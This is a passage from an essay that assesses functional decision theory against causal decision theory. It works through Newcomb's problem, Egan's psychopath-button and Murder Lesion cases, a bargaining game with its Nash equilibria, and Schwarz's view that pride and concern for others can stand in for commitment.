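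A pragmatic version of functional decision theory tries to do without a general definition of sameness. The agent starts with the act that has the highest U. It then looks for processes whose inputs and outputs it can match to its own, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, testing many inputs, or checking a predictor's record with randomized trials. It acts on a match only if doing so has a higher average value than the original act, allowing for the chance that the match is spurious. The two calculators match because we can translate between them by adding or removing minus signs. A hidden resemblance between the agent and the economy is irrelevant because no agent could find and use it.

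In Newcomb's problem, let m be the agent's credence that the forecast tracks its procedure. Taking one box is better by $999,000 if it does, and taking both is better by $1,000 if it doesn't, so one-boxing has the higher average when m is above 0.001. This turns MacAskill's sudden switch into an ordinary threshold, like those in every theory that compares averages. But the threshold is so low that the agent can take both boxes only if it is almost certain that the predictor isn't modeling it. The pragmatic version also assumes that an agent should treat a matching process as if it changed with the agent's own choice. A causal decision theorist can agree that her procedure matches the predictor's and still take both boxes.

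In Egan's cases, what the agent should do depends on where the arrows go. One case involves a button that kills all psychopaths. Soares and Levinstein assume that being a psychopath is partly a matter of what one's procedure would output. On that assumption, an arrow runs from the procedure to being a psychopath, and the agent shouldn't press the button.

Soares and Levinstein treat Murder Lesion differently. A lesion can't change the output of a fixed function on fixed inputs, so they assume that it sometimes overrides the procedure. On their figures, 20% of people have the lesion, a miss is worth −30 and a hit is worth 10. When the procedure is in control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, and refraining is worth 0. The functional decision theorist therefore shoots, which Egan thought plainly irrational. Soares and Levinstein grant that people who shoot may end up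 worse off on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside the procedure's control, which is much what two-boxers say about Newcomb's predictor.

### Policies against policies

Functional decision theory is most useful when agents actually share a procedure. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a woman can pay $1,000 to vote, and will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. Under the U formula, she should stay home if she doubts that the others will vote. If all ten run the same procedure on the same inputs, F is $999,000 for voting and zero for staying home. But those inputs include beliefs and values, so ten people could all accept functional decision theory and still reach different outputs because their beliefs or values differ.

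When two agents' procedures differ, they still have to predict each other. Suppose they must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. A firm policy is to insist on $60. A flexible policy is to split the money evenly, but to accept $40 from someone who insists. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff:

| | Second agent is firm | Second agent is flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent is firm | $0, $0 | $60, $40 |
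| First agent is flexible | $40, $60 | $50, $50 |

Exact copies will both be flexible, since F is $50 for being flexible and $0 for being firm. Other agents face a game with three Nash equilibria. In one, the first agent is firm and the second is flexible. In another, the roles are reversed. In the third, each is firm with probability 0.2. When choosing policies, these agents still have to settle on one of the equilibria.

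Adding arrows to the graph doesn't solve this. Suppose the second agent foresees the first agent's policy and makes the best reply. An arrow then runs from the first agent's procedure to the second agent's output, and F is $60 for being firm and $40 for being flexible. But if the first agent also responds to a forecast of the second, another arrow runs the other way. The arrows form a loop, so the agent can no longer set one node and work downstream from it. If each agent ignores the arrow that points at itself, both are firm and both get nothing, like the two drivers who each wanted to throw out the steering wheel first.

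### Dispositions and acts

MacAskill also complains that it is unclear what functional decision theory evaluates. We can judge a person's acts, but also her character, her dispositions or the procedure she uses to decide, and these judgments can differ. In chess, for instance, the aim is checkmate, but players usually do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares are judging agents when they say that functional agents get more of what they want, but they are judging an act when they say that one should leave the visible thousand behind.

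Soares and Levinstein say explicitly that their theory recommends acts and doesn't tell agents which procedure to have. So they can't defend the woman who takes the bomb just by pointing out that her disposition was a good one to have.

A causal decision theorist can also evaluate dispositions, by treating acquiring one as an act with its own U. As with binding, she can approve of becoming or building a one-boxer before the forecast and still think it irrational to take one box afterward. She doesn't need counterpossibles or a standard for when two processes run the same function, and she can use everything she observes.

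Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about as another way to make them resist blackmail. If paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $10,000, a man whose pride makes giving in feel as bad as losing a further $10,000 will refuse under the U formula. A blackmailer who foresees this will leave him alone. Concern for others similarly gives twins a reason to stay silent in their dilemma. In Schwarz's version, the prisoners serve two years in total if both stay silent and ten years in total otherwise, so a twin who minds the other's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent and sometimes does better.

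Schwarz uses this to answer an argument from evolution. The argument is that situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have come up often in our past, so we might expect natural selection to have produced agents who reason as functional decision theorists do. Schwarz replies that selection could have produced the same behavior by giving causal reasoners pride and concern for others. Agents with these values would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

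*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and, as its title suggests, presents the functional approach as a form of commitment. On that interpretation, much of the disagreement disappears, since causal decision theorists have always approved of committing early enough to influence a forecast. The two sides would still disagree about forecasts made too early to be influenced this way, including the one in the usual version of Newcomb's problem.
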